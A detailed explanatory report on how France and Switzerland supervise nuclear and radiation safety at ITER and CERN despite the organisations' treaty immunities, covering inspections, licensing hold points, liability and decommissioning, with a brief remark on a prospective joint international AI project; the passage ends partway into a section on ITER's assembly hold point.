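# How host states regulate the safety of international research facilities: ITER, CERN and the case of a joint AI project

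## Two international facilities and the problem of regulating them

ITER is a fusion reactor under construction at Cadarache in southern France. CERN is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva whose site crosses the French-Swiss border. Each belongs to an international organisation, a body that states create by treaty and that is legally separate from its members. The host states, France and Switzerland, have agreed not to send officials onto the premises without permission and to keep their courts from hearing most cases against the two organisations. But operating either facility produces radiation, people live near both, and French and Swiss authorities do supervise their safety.

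The same problem may soon arise for artificial intelligence. Some people propose that several states build the most capable AI models in a project they would jointly own and govern, like CERN or ITER. If the founders gave it the same legal protection, national regulators could not enforce their rules against it unless the founding treaty allowed it.

### Radiation and the two machines

Ionising radiation is radiation energetic enough to knock electrons out of atoms. In living tissue this damages DNA. A large exposure over a short time kills cells and causes radiation sickness, while a small one slightly raises the chance of cancer later in life. To calculate the dose from an exposure, specialists multiply the energy absorbed per kilogram of each organ by a factor for the type of radiation (1 for gamma rays, up to about 20 for neutrons) and a factor for the organ's sensitivity, then add the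 results. Dose is measured in sieverts, and everyday doses are given in thousandths of a sievert, or millisieverts (mSv). Natural sources give the average person between 2 and 3 mSv a year.

*Mise en œuvre, au CERN, de la directive européenne sur la radioprotection* (Forkel-Wirth, Algoet and colleagues, 2016), a talk on radiation protection at CERN, lists annual dose limits of 20 mSv for radiation workers and 0.3 mSv for members of the public. CERN plans its work to keep doses within 3 mSv for workers and 0.01 mSv for the public. In emergencies, the reference level for workers is 50 mSv, or 250 mSv when lives are at stake.

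Radiation can also make other materials radioactive, a process physicists call activation. When a neutron enters the nucleus of an atom, or a fast particle from a beam breaks a nucleus apart, what remains is often unstable and gives off radiation for anywhere from a fraction of a second to many years. A steel bracket, for example, can become radioactive enough that a worker should not stand beside it for long.

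ITER is an experiment to show that fusion can yield energy. Its seven members are China, the European Union (through Euratom, its atomic energy community), India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, which supply much of the equipment. Construction began in 2010. Magnets will hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost their electrons, inside a ring-shaped steel chamber called the vacuum vessel. The plasma will consist of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, whose nuclei will fuse. The goal is 500 megawatts for 400 seconds, according to the French nuclear safety regulator, ASNR (called ASN until the end of 2024). Each fusion releases one neutron, so at that power the plasma would give off roughly 180 billion billion neutrons a second. Because neutrons carry no electric charge, the magnets cannot hold them, and they fly into the surrounding structure and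 make it radioactive.

The other hazard at ITER is its tritium fuel, which is radioactive and has a half-life of about twelve years. Its radiation is too weak to get through skin, so it is harmful mainly when inhaled or swallowed. Because tritium is a form of hydrogen, it passes easily into water. ASNR considers the large quantities of tritium, the intense neutron flux and the activation together to be a serious radiation protection issue, and expects the waste to be difficult to manage. A disturbance puts out a fusion plasma, so it cannot run away as a fission chain reaction can. The accident to guard against is a leak of tritium or activated dust, and the vacuum vessel is the first barrier.

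CERN is older than ITER and poses a different hazard. European governments founded it in 1954 to stop their physicists from leaving and to have them work together. By 2016 it had 22 member states, about 2,500 employed staff and some 13,000 visiting users. Its accelerators, the largest of which is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), drive beams of particles to very high energies and collide them. In 2010 CERN and its two host states agreed on common definitions of the hazards from such beams, in a text that CERN submitted to its governing council (CERN, 2010). "Prompt radiation" exists only while a beam circulates. "Induced radioactivity" is activation by the beam, and it remains in the magnets and beam dumps after the machine is switched off, so workers who eventually have to go in and repair them face radioactive equipment.

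In 2014, during a long shutdown of all the accelerators, 148 of the 9,580 workers CERN monitored received a radiation dose of 1 mSv or more, according to Forkel-Wirth and colleagues. In 2015, 2 of 9,814 did. No monitored worker reached 5 mSv, a quarter of the legal limit, in any year from 2006 to 2015. These are CERN's own measurements of routine work, so they are a poor guide to what an accident might do. They suggest that maintenance workers are the most exposed people at CERN. A tritium leak at ITER, by contrast, could spread beyond the site.

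### Why states protect international organisations

In 2011 the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, defined an international organisation as one that is established by a treaty or similar instrument of international law and has its own international legal personality. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, reproduces this definition in its legal glossary. Legal personality means that the organisation itself signs contracts, owns buildings and goes to court. The ITER Organization got its personality from the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), usually called the ITER Agreement and printed in the Official Journal of the European Union. The organisation's listed capacities include obtaining licences, which is not in the corresponding list for CERN. Under the agreement, the members are not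 liable for what the organisation does.

An organisation of this kind has no territory, so it has to operate on the land of a state, usually one of its own members, which has police, tax inspectors and judges. If the host could search the offices or freeze the bank account whenever it disliked a decision, the other members would have paid for a laboratory that the host controlled. States therefore grant immunity, which protects the organisation from national courts and from enforcement against its property. The ITER Organization says its immunities are for "avoiding any means of pressure or control from a Member or Government". Forkel-Wirth and colleagues explain CERN's in nearly the same way, as a guard against direct influence by any single member state. Hosts accept this reasoning too. The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA), in *Immunity of International Organisations*, ties immunity to the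 independence that an organisation needs for its mission.

The companion rule, inviolability, bars national officials from entering the premises without the organisation's consent. Both rules usually appear in a headquarters agreement, the treaty between an organisation and its host that sets out immunities and duties on the site. Switzerland concluded one with CERN in 1955, and France did so in 1965. France and the ITER Organization signed theirs in November 2007. According to the ITER Organization, they needed a separate treaty because Euratom holds the European seat, so France hosts ITER without being a party to the ITER Agreement.

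International organisations normally undertake to provide another way of settling disputes in return for immunity, and they have generally considered arbitration the only suitable one for contracts with private firms, according to vLex's summary of *Groupement d'Entreprises Fougerolle v CERN*, a case brought by contractors. The International Law Commission has been working on the same arrangement. *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties* (Fife, 2026) presents draft guidelines under which states are to respect immunity because it protects "independent and effective" functioning, while organisations are to offer private parties appropriate means of settlement. This helps a builder with an unpaid bill, and perhaps a neighbour who has already suffered harm, but it does little for a neighbour who wants the machine checked before it starts.

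### What immunity does to a safety regulator

These rules conflict with a nuclear regulator's ordinary powers. An inspector can turn up unannounced at a commercial power station, but Article 3 of CERN's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* (2004) bars public officials from entering CERN without the express consent of the Director-General or a deputy. It presumes consent only in a fire or similar disaster when there is no time to ask. A regulator can order a commercial operator to stop work, but the ITER Organization is immune from "any form of administrative or provisional judicial constraint" under Article 4 of its *Agreement on the privileges and immunities*, a further treaty that six of ITER's seven members signed, all but the United States. Prosecutors also cannot take the organisation to a criminal court, and bailiffs cannot seize its equipment. The main exceptions concern car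 accidents, the enforcement of arbitration awards and the debts of employees.

An organisation can waive its immunity, but its member states decide whether it does. ITER's governing council must waive immunity when keeping it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the organisation or its members. The council itself judges whether those conditions hold, and the ITER Agreement requires that decision to be unanimous. A single member, however far from the site in Provence, could therefore block a waiver concerning a leak there.

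People in the host state bear the risk, but the power to deal with it lies elsewhere. They would breathe the tritium or drink the contaminated water, and they expect their government to protect them. The *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l'Organisation Européenne* (1955), CERN's headquarters agreement, relieves Switzerland of any international responsibility for what CERN does on Swiss soil. This protects the Swiss government against claims from other states but does not reduce the risk to people in Geneva.

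How far national law applies on the site of an international facility is debatable. Roy (2007), a member of a safety unit at CERN, said in the talk *Licensing procedure for LHC* that national laws "are not applicable". The treaties are less absolute. Article 14 of CERN's protocol obliges the organisation to cooperate with national authorities to facilitate the observance of laws on public health, safety at work and the environment, which would be an odd duty if those laws had no bearing on the site. The better reading is probably that such laws carry some weight there but that the host cannot enforce them on the site against the organisation. A duty to cooperate also doesn't settle what happens when the regulator thinks a machine is unsafe and the operator disagrees.

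The host keeps some power to act in an emergency. In its 1955 agreement with CERN, Switzerland reserved the right to take any useful precaution in the interest of its own security, though it must contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow and agree with it on how to protect the organisation's interests. Either party can take a dispute over the agreement's interpretation to a three-member tribunal. The security power is a serious one, but a government is unlikely to invoke it over a routine fault such as a badly documented weld.

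If the members dropped immunity on safety matters, an official who could stop a machine because it was dangerous could also stop it because his government was in a dispute with another member, and outsiders might not be able to tell the difference. Any safety arrangement for such a facility has to give someone the power to say no while assuring the other members that it will be used only for safety.

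### Safety cases, and three ways of judging them

Much of a nuclear regulator's work is reading. The operator writes a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the facility is safe enough for a stated use. The regulator questions the safety case and later visits the site to check whether the operator is following it. The burden of proof is on the operator, which knows the machine best.

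The LHC had a safety report, although CERN held no national licence. According to Roy, the report ran to 832 pages. The first part described the site and its surroundings, the machine and its operation, the waste, an inventory of risks, experience with earlier machines and the eventual dismantling. The second part had to show that all this was acceptable, covering nuclear risks, the effects of normal running, worst-case scenarios, quality assurance and safety tests. A further 135 pages of operating rules set out, among other things, the machine's operating limits and what staff should do in an incident. CERN was to rewrite the report at each stage, from design through construction and operation to decommissioning, because a safety argument that holds for the design may not hold for the machine as built.

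Someone must then decide whether the argument is good enough. The members of an international organisation can leave that decision to the host's regulator by accepting the host's safety law, as ITER's members did in Article 14 of their agreement. The regulator already exists, has staff and experience, and can refuse approval. The drawback is that the other members depend on the good faith of one country's officials. Roy thought this drawback outweighed the benefits. He advised that an intergovernmental organisation should never waive its rights, "for example by agreeing to abide by a national licensing scheme". He gave this advice in September 2007, about ten months after ITER's seven members had signed a treaty accepting the host's safety law.

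CERN and its host states, France and Switzerland, supervise its safety jointly under a tripartite agreement of 2010, in force since September 2011, which is set out in the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française* (2010). CERN keeps its immunity and writes its own safety rules, and French and Swiss authorities examine the rules and visit the site on terms all three parties have agreed. No single government is in charge, which suits the other member states, but the regulators' influence depends a good deal on CERN's willingness to cooperate.

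The organisation can also supervise itself. This is roughly what happens when a treaty grants immunity and contains no further provisions on safety. An internal safety department checks the work, but the managers responsible for the schedule decide what to do when it objects. The organisation's engineers may well be the most competent people available, and the host state has no regulatory power to misuse. However, outsiders have only the organisation's word that the machine is safe. Even CERN's agreement with its host states leaves a small area of self-supervision, since CERN decides freely, and on its sole responsibility, how to move radioactive materials within its own site.

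## How ITER's treaty places it under French safety law

Article 14 of the ITER Agreement places ITER under French safety law. It requires the ITER Organization to "observe applicable national laws and regulations of the Host State" on the health and safety of workers and the public, nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing, nuclear materials, the environment, and security against malicious acts. The list does not include French tax law or most French employment law.

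Article 12 grants the organisation the privileges and immunities it needs for its work, but under Article 12(4) these do not "diminish or affect" its duty to comply with the laws covered by Article 14. The organisation therefore cannot claim that its immunity exempts it from a French safety rule. Similarly, an ambassador has to keep to the speed limit even though no French judge can fine him for breaking it.

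### Why France needed a second treaty

Euratom, not France, signed the ITER Agreement. *The International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER) International Organisation* (Grammatico-Vidal, 2009) explains that it was doubtful whether Euratom's signature alone could commit France to ITER's immunities, and that French courts disregard immunities that have no proper basis in French law. Grammatico-Vidal was then head legal adviser at the French agency that supports the project. The headquarters agreement of November 2007 removed the doubt. The French parliament approved it in February 2008, and it entered into force on 9 April. The government published it in *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2008).

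The agreement secured the immunities and set out how French supervision would work. In a report to the French Senate, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères*, Pintat (2008) described most of the agreement's provisions as standard for such treaties but noted a particular emphasis on safety and security.

Most of the safety provisions are in an annex. Article 2 of the annex requires the organisation to follow French law in guaranteeing the safety of its "basic nuclear installation", the French legal class for large nuclear facilities. The duty applies from construction to dismantling and covers all equipment inside the perimeter, including equipment not needed to operate the machine. Other articles require the organisation to report incidents without delay and to seek approval for shipments of radioactive material, and they allow French officials to take their own samples.

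ASNR still relies on this annex. Its April 2026 decision on which technical rules apply to ITER's vacuum vessel, *Décision nº 2026-DC-042* (2026), cites Article 2 of the annex before any French statute. The decision gives the organisation twelve months to list the safety requirements it has set for the vessel and requires an outside body to check the manufacturing and installation work.

### Inspections on inviolable premises

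Article 3 of the headquarters agreement makes ITER's buildings, archives and documents inviolable, but provides for inspectors to enter the buildings. For each period, the French authorities and ITER's Director-General agree on a programme of announced and unannounced inspections, with a minimum and a maximum number. For nuclear safety, the agreement set these at five and ten a year, and the French side could propose new figures after the first twelve months. The Director-General is treated as having consented in advance to every inspection in the programme and to any that follow the discovery of an anomaly, which do not count towards the maximum. Any other visit needs the Director-General's permission, except in a fire or similar event.

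The organisation thus consented to inspections once, by treaty, and did not have to consent again to each visit. In return, it got a limit on the number of routine visits. The limit does not seem to matter much in practice, because ASNR carried out only five inspections in 2025, according to the ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026), and five is the minimum in the 2007 text.

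On 30 July 2026, ASNR inspectors arrived unannounced to check how ITER deals with deviations from its own requirements. They looked at the casings of the neutral beam injectors, machines that will heat the plasma with fast atoms. A record of the settings used for one weld had gone missing, and the weld had been redone. The inspectors found no formal check on such records. In its *Lettre de suite de l'inspection du 30 juillet 2026* (2026), ASNR asked how the organisation controls such welds and gave it two months to reply. It also reminded the Director-General that he was responsible for correcting every finding, including those that had not led to a formal request. ASNR threatened no penalty and said it would put the letter online.

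Article 13 of the annex called for an additional protocol on visits by labour inspectors. The Director-General and a French minister agreed on it through an exchange of letters in January 2009, Grammatico-Vidal reported, but the French parliament did not approve it until April 2010, according to the ITER Organization. Inspectors' visits therefore had no ratified procedure for two years after the headquarters agreement took effect. Another protocol, published in September 2008, protects French classified information.

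### Whether ITER has to obey French orders

The drafters of Article 14 required ITER to "observe" French rules rather than making it subject to the jurisdiction of the French authorities. On a narrow reading, ITER owes its members a duty to follow those rules, and French officials may point out a breach but cannot compel ITER to act. The agreement on privileges and immunities gives this reading some support, since it protects ITER from administrative constraint and makes no exception for nuclear safety.

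The rest of the ITER Agreement makes the narrow reading hard to defend. Article 14 covers licensing, and nobody can observe a licensing law unless some authority can grant or refuse the licence. Article 7 makes the Director-General responsible for obtaining the permits. It also forbids the Director-General and staff from taking instructions from any government, but "without prejudice to Article 14". That qualification would have little purpose if French safety authorities could not give them instructions.

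Article 12 of the annex to the headquarters agreement covers disagreements between ITER and the French authorities about whether ITER is complying with safety law. The authorities notify ITER of the corrections they consider necessary and set a deadline. If the deadline passes without a solution, they may take or impose any protective measure, and in urgent cases they may order ITER to suspend operation. If the risk is serious and imminent, they need not wait for the deadline.

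ITER probably has to obey French orders within the seven fields, and both sides act as though it does. ASNR sent the organisation a draft of its decision on the vacuum vessel before adopting it, and the organisation replied in March 2026 that it had no comments. The decision also seems to be binding rather than advisory, since it gives the organisation two months to challenge it before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

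It is less clear whether ASNR can penalise the organisation. Neither the headquarters agreement nor its annex mentions fines. Unless the council waived the organisation's immunity, nobody could prosecute it or forcibly collect a fine, even if ASNR could impose one. Staff have immunity for official acts, even after they leave, so a criminal court could not try an engineer for something done on duty. The Director-General has the same privileges as the head of a diplomatic mission. French nationals on the staff also have immunity, which Pintat noted was different from other agreements of this kind.

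Grammatico-Vidal argued that an international organisation's immunities are absolute unless it expressly waives them, so the treaty had to provide for waiver if French law was to have any effect. But the council must agree to a waiver unanimously, which makes waivers impractical when a regulator needs to act quickly. Article 12 of the annex looks like a better basis for French orders, because the organisation agreed to it in advance.

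That article is still hard to reconcile with the rest of the headquarters agreement. Article 4 repeats the immunity from administrative constraint, and an order to stop a reactor is surely a constraint. France could argue that the annex is an integral part of the agreement and more specific than Article 4. The organisation could reply that six of its members had granted the immunity in a separate treaty, and that a bilateral agreement with France could not narrow it. France probably has the better case, since that treaty allows the headquarters agreement to set the procedure for cooperation on safety and licensing. The question remains open because the reactor has not yet run and France has had no occasion to order it to stop.

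### What France could do if ITER refused

If inspectors believed the running reactor was leaking tritium and the Director-General refused to shut it down, the French authorities could immediately order a suspension. They could also enter the site, because the agreement presumes consent to entry when an event threatens public safety, but the texts do not specify who would then switch off the reactor.

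Either side could demand arbitration under Article 19 of the headquarters agreement. The article sets up no tribunal or timetable, so the parties would first have to meet and agree on a procedure, and an unwilling party could probably delay arbitration for a long time. Nothing in the agreement suspends the French measures in the meantime, which favours the regulator. The dispute clause in the ITER Agreement would be less useful. It provides for consultation and then mediation by the chair of the council, with arbitration only if both sides agree. France is not a party to that treaty, so Euratom would have to bring the complaint.

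Euratom also has a veto that protects the French regulator, because Council decisions on matters under Article 14 require Euratom's agreement. Under the voting rules in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006), Euratom has three votes during construction, the other members have one each, and six votes are enough to pass a decision. Without the veto, the six non-European members could instruct the Director-General to defy ASNR. But the veto belongs to Euratom, so a French government that wanted to use it would need the support of its European partners.

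France's most useful powers require no force. The licence contains hold points, which are steps that ITER may not take until the regulator consents. The regulator can withhold consent without seizing property or arresting anyone, and ITER would have to break its own treaty to go ahead. The regulator used this power in January 2022, when it refused to let ITER begin assembling the vacuum vessel.

France could also block shipments to the site. The headquarters agreement exempts ITER's imports from prohibitions and restrictions, except those consistent with the safety laws in Article 14. Tritium shipments also need any transport approvals that French law requires. Without tritium, ITER cannot carry out the experiments that create most of the radiation hazard.

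Most people on the site have no immunity, because the immunities cover only the organisation and its staff. As Grammatico-Vidal stressed, they do not turn the site into a territory with its own law. According to the ITER Organization, it directly employed 1,311 people at the end of 2025, while about 6,015 worked on the site during the year. A French court can try a building contractor for an unsafe scaffold at ITER, as it could anywhere else in France. None of this would make a determined Director-General stop a machine that was already running, but it would make open defiance harder.

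### Who is responsible for parts made abroad

French nuclear law holds a single operator responsible for safety, and at ITER that operator is the organisation. According to Grammatico-Vidal, it took on the role when it applied for permission to build. France authorised construction by decree in November 2012. ASN's *Décision n° 2013-DC-0379* (2013), which set the first detailed requirements, names the organisation as "l'exploitant" (the operator).

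The ITER Organization is an unusual operator because it buys only a small part of its own machine. According to the European Commission, the members supply more than 80% of the construction resources in kind; the Commission counted about 90 packages of components. Each member has a domestic agency, a separate legal body that signs the contracts with manufacturers. The ITER Organization specifies the parts, then accepts them, assembles them and shows that they are fit for use.

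If a component arrives with a bad weld, ASNR writes to the Director-General, even though the manufacturer's contract may be with an agency in Asia. The organisation can refuse the part, but it cannot take the work away from a member that does it badly unless that member agrees, because the council may change the allocation of packages only with the consent of the members concerned. In 2022 the organisation found that several vacuum vessel sectors it had already accepted were out of tolerance at the edges where they had to be joined, and it repaired them.

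ITER's founders planned field teams in each member's territory to oversee quality, and the ITER Agreement makes the Director-General responsible for the fitness of components. The regulator, ASNR, checks how the organisation oversees its suppliers, which was the subject of its *Lettre de suite de l'inspection du 23 avril 2026* (2026). ASNR can hold the operator responsible for an overseas factory, but immediate pressure on that factory has to come through the operator and the domestic agency.

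### Who pays for damage

A person harmed by a tritium leak from ITER would be in a weaker legal position than someone harmed by a leak from an ordinary French nuclear power station. The Paris Convention of 1960 makes the operator of a fission plant pay for nuclear damage without proof of fault. It also caps the operator's liability, requires insurance or another financial guarantee, and sends all claims to a single court. But it defines nuclear fuel as fissionable material, and Grammatico-Vidal reported in 2009 that this left ITER outside the convention.

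Article 15 of the ITER Agreement applies instead. It requires the organisation to "compensate appropriately" for damage it causes, to the extent that it is liable under "the relevant law", which the article does not identify. The council must approve the details of compensation unanimously. If the cost exceeds the annual budget and any insurance, the members must consult about raising the budget, and any increase also requires a unanimous vote.

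The article also preserves the organisation's immunity, so a victim could not sue it in a French court unless the council agreed. Article 14 does not change this, because civil liability is not one of its seven fields. Grammatico-Vidal saw a case for extending the Paris Convention to fusion, although she expected an amendment to take several years and thought the organisation would have to give up its immunity on the subject. Much of her argument concerned the operator, which she warned could face unlimited liability that no insurer would cover without the convention.

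French authorities have broad powers to prevent an accident, but if one happens, compensation for local people depends heavily on the goodwill of ITER's seven members, any one of which can block it.

### Who takes the reactor apart

France will decommission ITER, largely with the members' money. Under Article 16 of the ITER Agreement, the organisation builds up a decommissioning fund during operation. After the last experiments, it has up to five years to bring the facilities into a condition agreed with France. It then hands France the buildings, the machine and the fund, and has no further liability unless they have agreed otherwise. According to Pintat, some of the reactor's materials will need storage for about a hundred years, well beyond the life of the organisation.

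Pintat reported an estimated decommissioning cost of 565 million euros in 2005 prices. Europe pays 34%, Japan and the United States 13% each, and the other four members 10% each. The estimate predates construction, so it is a weak guide to the final cost.

The annex to the headquarters agreement sets out who pays for cost changes that arise before the handover. The organisation pays for those caused by changes in the design, the research programme, the schedule or international standards, or by the machine turning out to be more radioactive than expected. France pays for those caused by changes in French decommissioning or waste law that go beyond international standards, or by changes in the unit cost of dismantling or storing waste. A joint committee with equal numbers from each side advises ITER's council on who should pay in a given case.

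This protects the other members from a host that might tighten its rules at their expense, but it also gives the French treasury a reason to oppose stricter rules on decommissioning. The agreement may also leave a gap in decommissioning funding. Any member except Euratom has been free to give notice of withdrawal since the treaty's tenth anniversary in 2017. A member that leaves during operation must still pay its share of decommissioning costs, but for one that leaves during construction, the agreement mentions only construction costs.

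### Why the members accepted French law

ITER came under French safety law because its members chose to build it at Cadarache, in France. By December 2003 the negotiations were deadlocked between Cadarache and Rokkasho, in Japan, and ministers did not settle on Cadarache until June 2005. According to the European Commission, Japan received several concessions in exchange. Euratom and Japan would each put 339 million euros into joint fusion research in Japan. Euratom would also support a Japanese candidate for Director-General, accept a larger Japanese share of the staff, and pass to Japanese suppliers a part of its own contribution worth about 10% of the construction costs. None of these concessions limited the French regulator's powers.

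The Commission explained Article 14 as a consequence of the choice of site. ITER would be a basic nuclear installation under French law, and "consequently" the organisation would observe French safety law. That is the host party's account, and the other six governments may have had their own reasons. Grammatico-Vidal went further and read the clause as a sign that the partners wanted French nuclear safety rules to govern the project. The treaty's preamble gives her reading some support, since it mentions demonstrating safety and promoting the social acceptability of fusion. It is also hard to imagine France allowing a large stock of tritium in Provence on any other terms.

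Fusion machines were not automatically classed as nuclear installations. Tore Supra, an earlier fusion experiment at Cadarache, came under French environmental law for industrial sites, and its British counterpart, JET, came under the equivalent British law. Grammatico-Vidal suggested that national classifications differ and that such machines may hold too little radioactive material to reach the threshold for a nuclear installation. Article 14 refers to "applicable" French law, so the members accepted whatever classification France gave ITER and any later changes to the rules.

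ITER's members could have avoided the problem of immunity by not making ITER an international organisation. The Institut Laue-Langevin, which operates a research reactor in France, is instead a non-commercial partnership with French, German and British owners. ITER's members wanted the status of an international organisation but, unlike CERN's members, accepted national safety law along with it. Grammatico-Vidal described ITER as the first basic nuclear installation in France with an international organisation as its operator.

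The terms probably made French safety law easier for the members to accept. They had a limit on routine nuclear inspections, a right to arbitration and protection against some of the costs of changes in French law. Europe was also to pay about 45% of the construction costs and each of the other members about 9%, so if a French regulator stopped the project for political reasons, Europe, including France, would lose the most money.

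## How France licenses ITER step by step

French law splits the licensing of a basic nuclear installation (BNI) between the government and the regulator. The government decides whether an operator may build the installation, in a creation decree that the Prime Minister signs after hearing the regulator's advice. The regulator then sets technical requirements, approves or refuses particular steps, and inspects the site. Article 14 of ITER's treaty required it to go through this procedure as a French operator would. At the time, the main rules were in a government decree of 2007. *Décret no 2019-190 du 14 mars 2019* (2019) moved them into France's Environment Code, effective April 2019.

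### The application and its reviewers

The ITER Organization first applied for permission to build in January 2008, about three months after its founding treaty took effect. It filed a new version in March 2010 and updated it five times by April 2011, according to the preamble of the creation decree, *Décret no 2012-1248 du 9 novembre 2012* (Journal officiel, 2012).

The main document in the file was the preliminary safety report, which set out the safety case for ITER before it was built. In it, the ITER Organization had to identify what could go wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, a loss of vacuum, a fire, an earthquake or a plane crash, and show how the design would prevent an accident, detect it or limit the harm in each case.

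The public could read the report during an inquiry that ran from 15 June to 4 August 2011, after which the commission of inquiry wrote its own report with reasoned conclusions. The state's environmental authority had given its opinion in March. The local information commission, a forum where elected officials, associations and unions follow a nuclear site, adopted its opinion in July. The regional prefect gave an opinion in September, and the European Commission gave one in June 2012. All these opinions were advisory.

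Meanwhile, IRSN, the public institute that then advised the regulator, ASN, analysed the file along with a standing group of experts. The ITER Organization responded in November 2011 with a letter of numbered commitments, and ASN sent it a list of numbered requests in June 2012. Many of these later became law, and ASN cited 31 of the commitments and 16 of the requests in its technical requirements for ITER. Request 11, for example, concerned whether the reactor building would stay leak-tight if several failures happened together. The ITER Organization later had to settle this before pouring the concrete under the reactor.

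### What the government decided

ASN only advised on whether France should authorise ITER. It heard representatives of the local commission and the ITER Organization on 30 October 2012, and a week later it approved the government's draft decree in *Avis n°2012-AV-0172 de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 6 novembre 2012* (2012). Prime Minister Jean-Marc Ayrault signed it on 9 November.

The signed decree is stricter than the draft that ASN had approved three days earlier. The draft said that ITER's design and operation were to "aim" to limit the consequences of certain accidents. The signed decree requires them to limit those consequences, which an inspector can more easily enforce. The draft also let ASN demand proof that the detritiation system, which removes tritium from the air inside the buildings, works as intended. The signed decree obliges the operator to submit that proof before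 ASN authorises it to receive tritium or start up the installation.

The decree also limits ITER to 4 kg of tritium, about 1 kg of it in the vacuum vessel, and to 700 megawatts of fusion power. The operator must limit the consequences of a dust or hydrogen explosion in the vessel, and must entirely prevent other accidents, such as the fall of the lift that carries activated components. The operator must also review the safety of the whole installation every ten years.

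The decree gives ITER until November 2037, 25 years after the decree's publication, to enter service, which it defines as the first plasma made of deuterium alone. Deuterium nuclei release neutrons when they fuse, so the machine starts to become significantly radioactive at that stage.

Changing the installation's boundary also requires a government decree. In August 2025 the ITER Organization asked to bring some non-radioactive drainage and wastewater facilities inside the BNI's boundary. In December a minister sent a draft decree to the regulator, by then called ASNR, which approved it in *Avis no 2026-AV-021 de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection* (2026).

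Ministers also have an emergency power to intervene at nuclear sites. Marc Mortureux, a ministry official, told a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that a minister who saw grave risks could act without waiting for the regulator's opinion, or even against it. He knew of no case of a minister acting without that opinion. But neither the creation decree nor ASN's requirements for ITER allow a minister to give a consent that the regulator has refused.

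### What the regulator requires

A year after the decree, ASN adopted 68 numbered requirements for ITER's design and construction in *Décision no 2013-DC-0379 de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 12 novembre 2013* (2013). It had first taken comments from the ITER Organization, then invited comments from the public for three weeks and received none. ASN was still reviewing how ITER would withstand extreme events, a study it had ordered after the 2011 Fukushima accident, but decided not to wait for the results because design and construction were already moving ahead.

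Many of the requirements are figures that the engineers must design to. The structures must withstand a lifetime neutron exposure of 0.3 megawatt-years per square metre. The detritiation system must be at least 99% effective in normal operation and at least 90% effective during a fire in an area that could affect it. Others are operating rules, such as the rule that only one of the automated casks that carry activated components may move at a time.

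A few requirements concern ITER's unusual structure. The operator has to take the project's international character into account when it supervises the domestic agencies and their suppliers and passes safety requirements down to them. It must also involve whoever will dismantle the reactor in technical and financial choices that affect dismantling. ASN called this essential in its 2012 opinion and used its own powers to make it binding in 2013.

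ASN also required regular reports. Every quarter, the ITER Organization must list the work on safety-related equipment planned for the next six months and identify the steps that would be hard to reverse. Every month, it must list certain deviations from requirements found on the construction site. ASN can change all these requirements by its own resolution, as it did in 2015 and 2017, without going back to the Prime Minister.

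### Hold points

ASN set hold points, where work must wait for its consent, at steps that are hard to undo, such as pouring concrete and assembling the vessel. If it had given the ITER Organization its requirements in 2013 and checked only the finished machine decades later, a serious mistake in the foundations would have been nearly impossible to correct, and seven governments would already have spent billions on what stood on top of them. Later consents, on tritium and deuterium, come before the machine becomes radioactive and much harder to repair by hand.

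The ITER Organization had to "justify and demonstrate" a list of points about the concrete under the reactor. The operator bears the burden of proof, so ASN can refuse a design because the operator has left an important question open, without showing that the design is dangerous.

ASN's resolution labels three steps "hold points", but the resolution and the creation decree also require the regulator's consent for several others.

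| Step | Where the rule is | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pouring the slab that supports the reactor | Requirement 174-09 | ASN consented in July 2014 |
| Building the cell for the neutral beam injectors | Requirement 174-08 | Inspectors visited the cell in March 2025 |
| Starting to assemble the reactor inside the cryostat | Requirement 174-07 | ASN refused in January 2022; new application planned for 2026 |
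| Experiments with hydrogen and helium | Requirement 174-20 | Still to come |
| Using the reactor building's overhead cranes after assembly | Requirement 174-44 | Still to come |
| Raising the plasma current above 15 million amperes | Creation decree, Article 2 | Still to come, if ITER wants it |
| Receiving tritium before the installation enters service | Creation decree, Article 3 | Still to come |
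| Entering service, with the first deuterium plasma | Creation decree, Articles 2 and 3 | Still to come |
| First plasma of deuterium and tritium | Creation decree, Article 4 | Still to come |

For the injector cell, the ITER Organization had to show, among other things, that the north wall would have no gaps and would be thick enough that the area outside would need no radiation controls. ASN presumably consented, since the cell now exists.

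### The slab under the reactor

On 10 July 2014, ASN consented to the slab in *Décision no 2014-DRC-028511 du président de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire* (2014). The ITER Organization had made its case in five letters between July 2012 and January 2014. It had to show that the reactor's supports were robust and that the building's second containment system would stay leak-tight under combined accidents. It also had to show that the surrounding gallery would stay tight despite a failure of the cryostat, the large steel vessel that encloses the reactor and keeps its magnets cold. The organization had to rule out any accident in the galleries that would release helium and radioactive material together. Containment also had to hold if the cargo lift fell, and at the joints with the building where robots will handle activated parts.

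ASN accepted all five points but attached a condition. In 2014 it asked the ITER Organization for a self-contained file on the design of the supports, so that it could check, before any equipment was installed, that the equipment would not overload them. The check had to use the final design and take place before ASN lifted the hold point on assembly. The condition does not appear in the decision itself, but *Iter INB no 174* (2022), ASN's letter refusing to let assembly begin, describes it.

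The condition let construction continue while the design was unfinished, but at the operator's risk. Once the concrete had set, the slab and its supports could carry only a limited weight, and any later addition to the machine had to stay within that limit. If the design grew too heavy, the ITER Organization would have to find a solution or be refused permission to assemble the reactor. In January 2022 ASN found that the condition had not been met.

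### Requirement 174-07

Requirement 174-07 sets the hold point on assembly of the tokamak, ITER's ring-shaped fusion machine. Under its first sentence, the start of assembly of the tokamak's equipment inside the cryostat is "soumis à l'accord préalable de l'ASN" (subject to ASN's prior consent).

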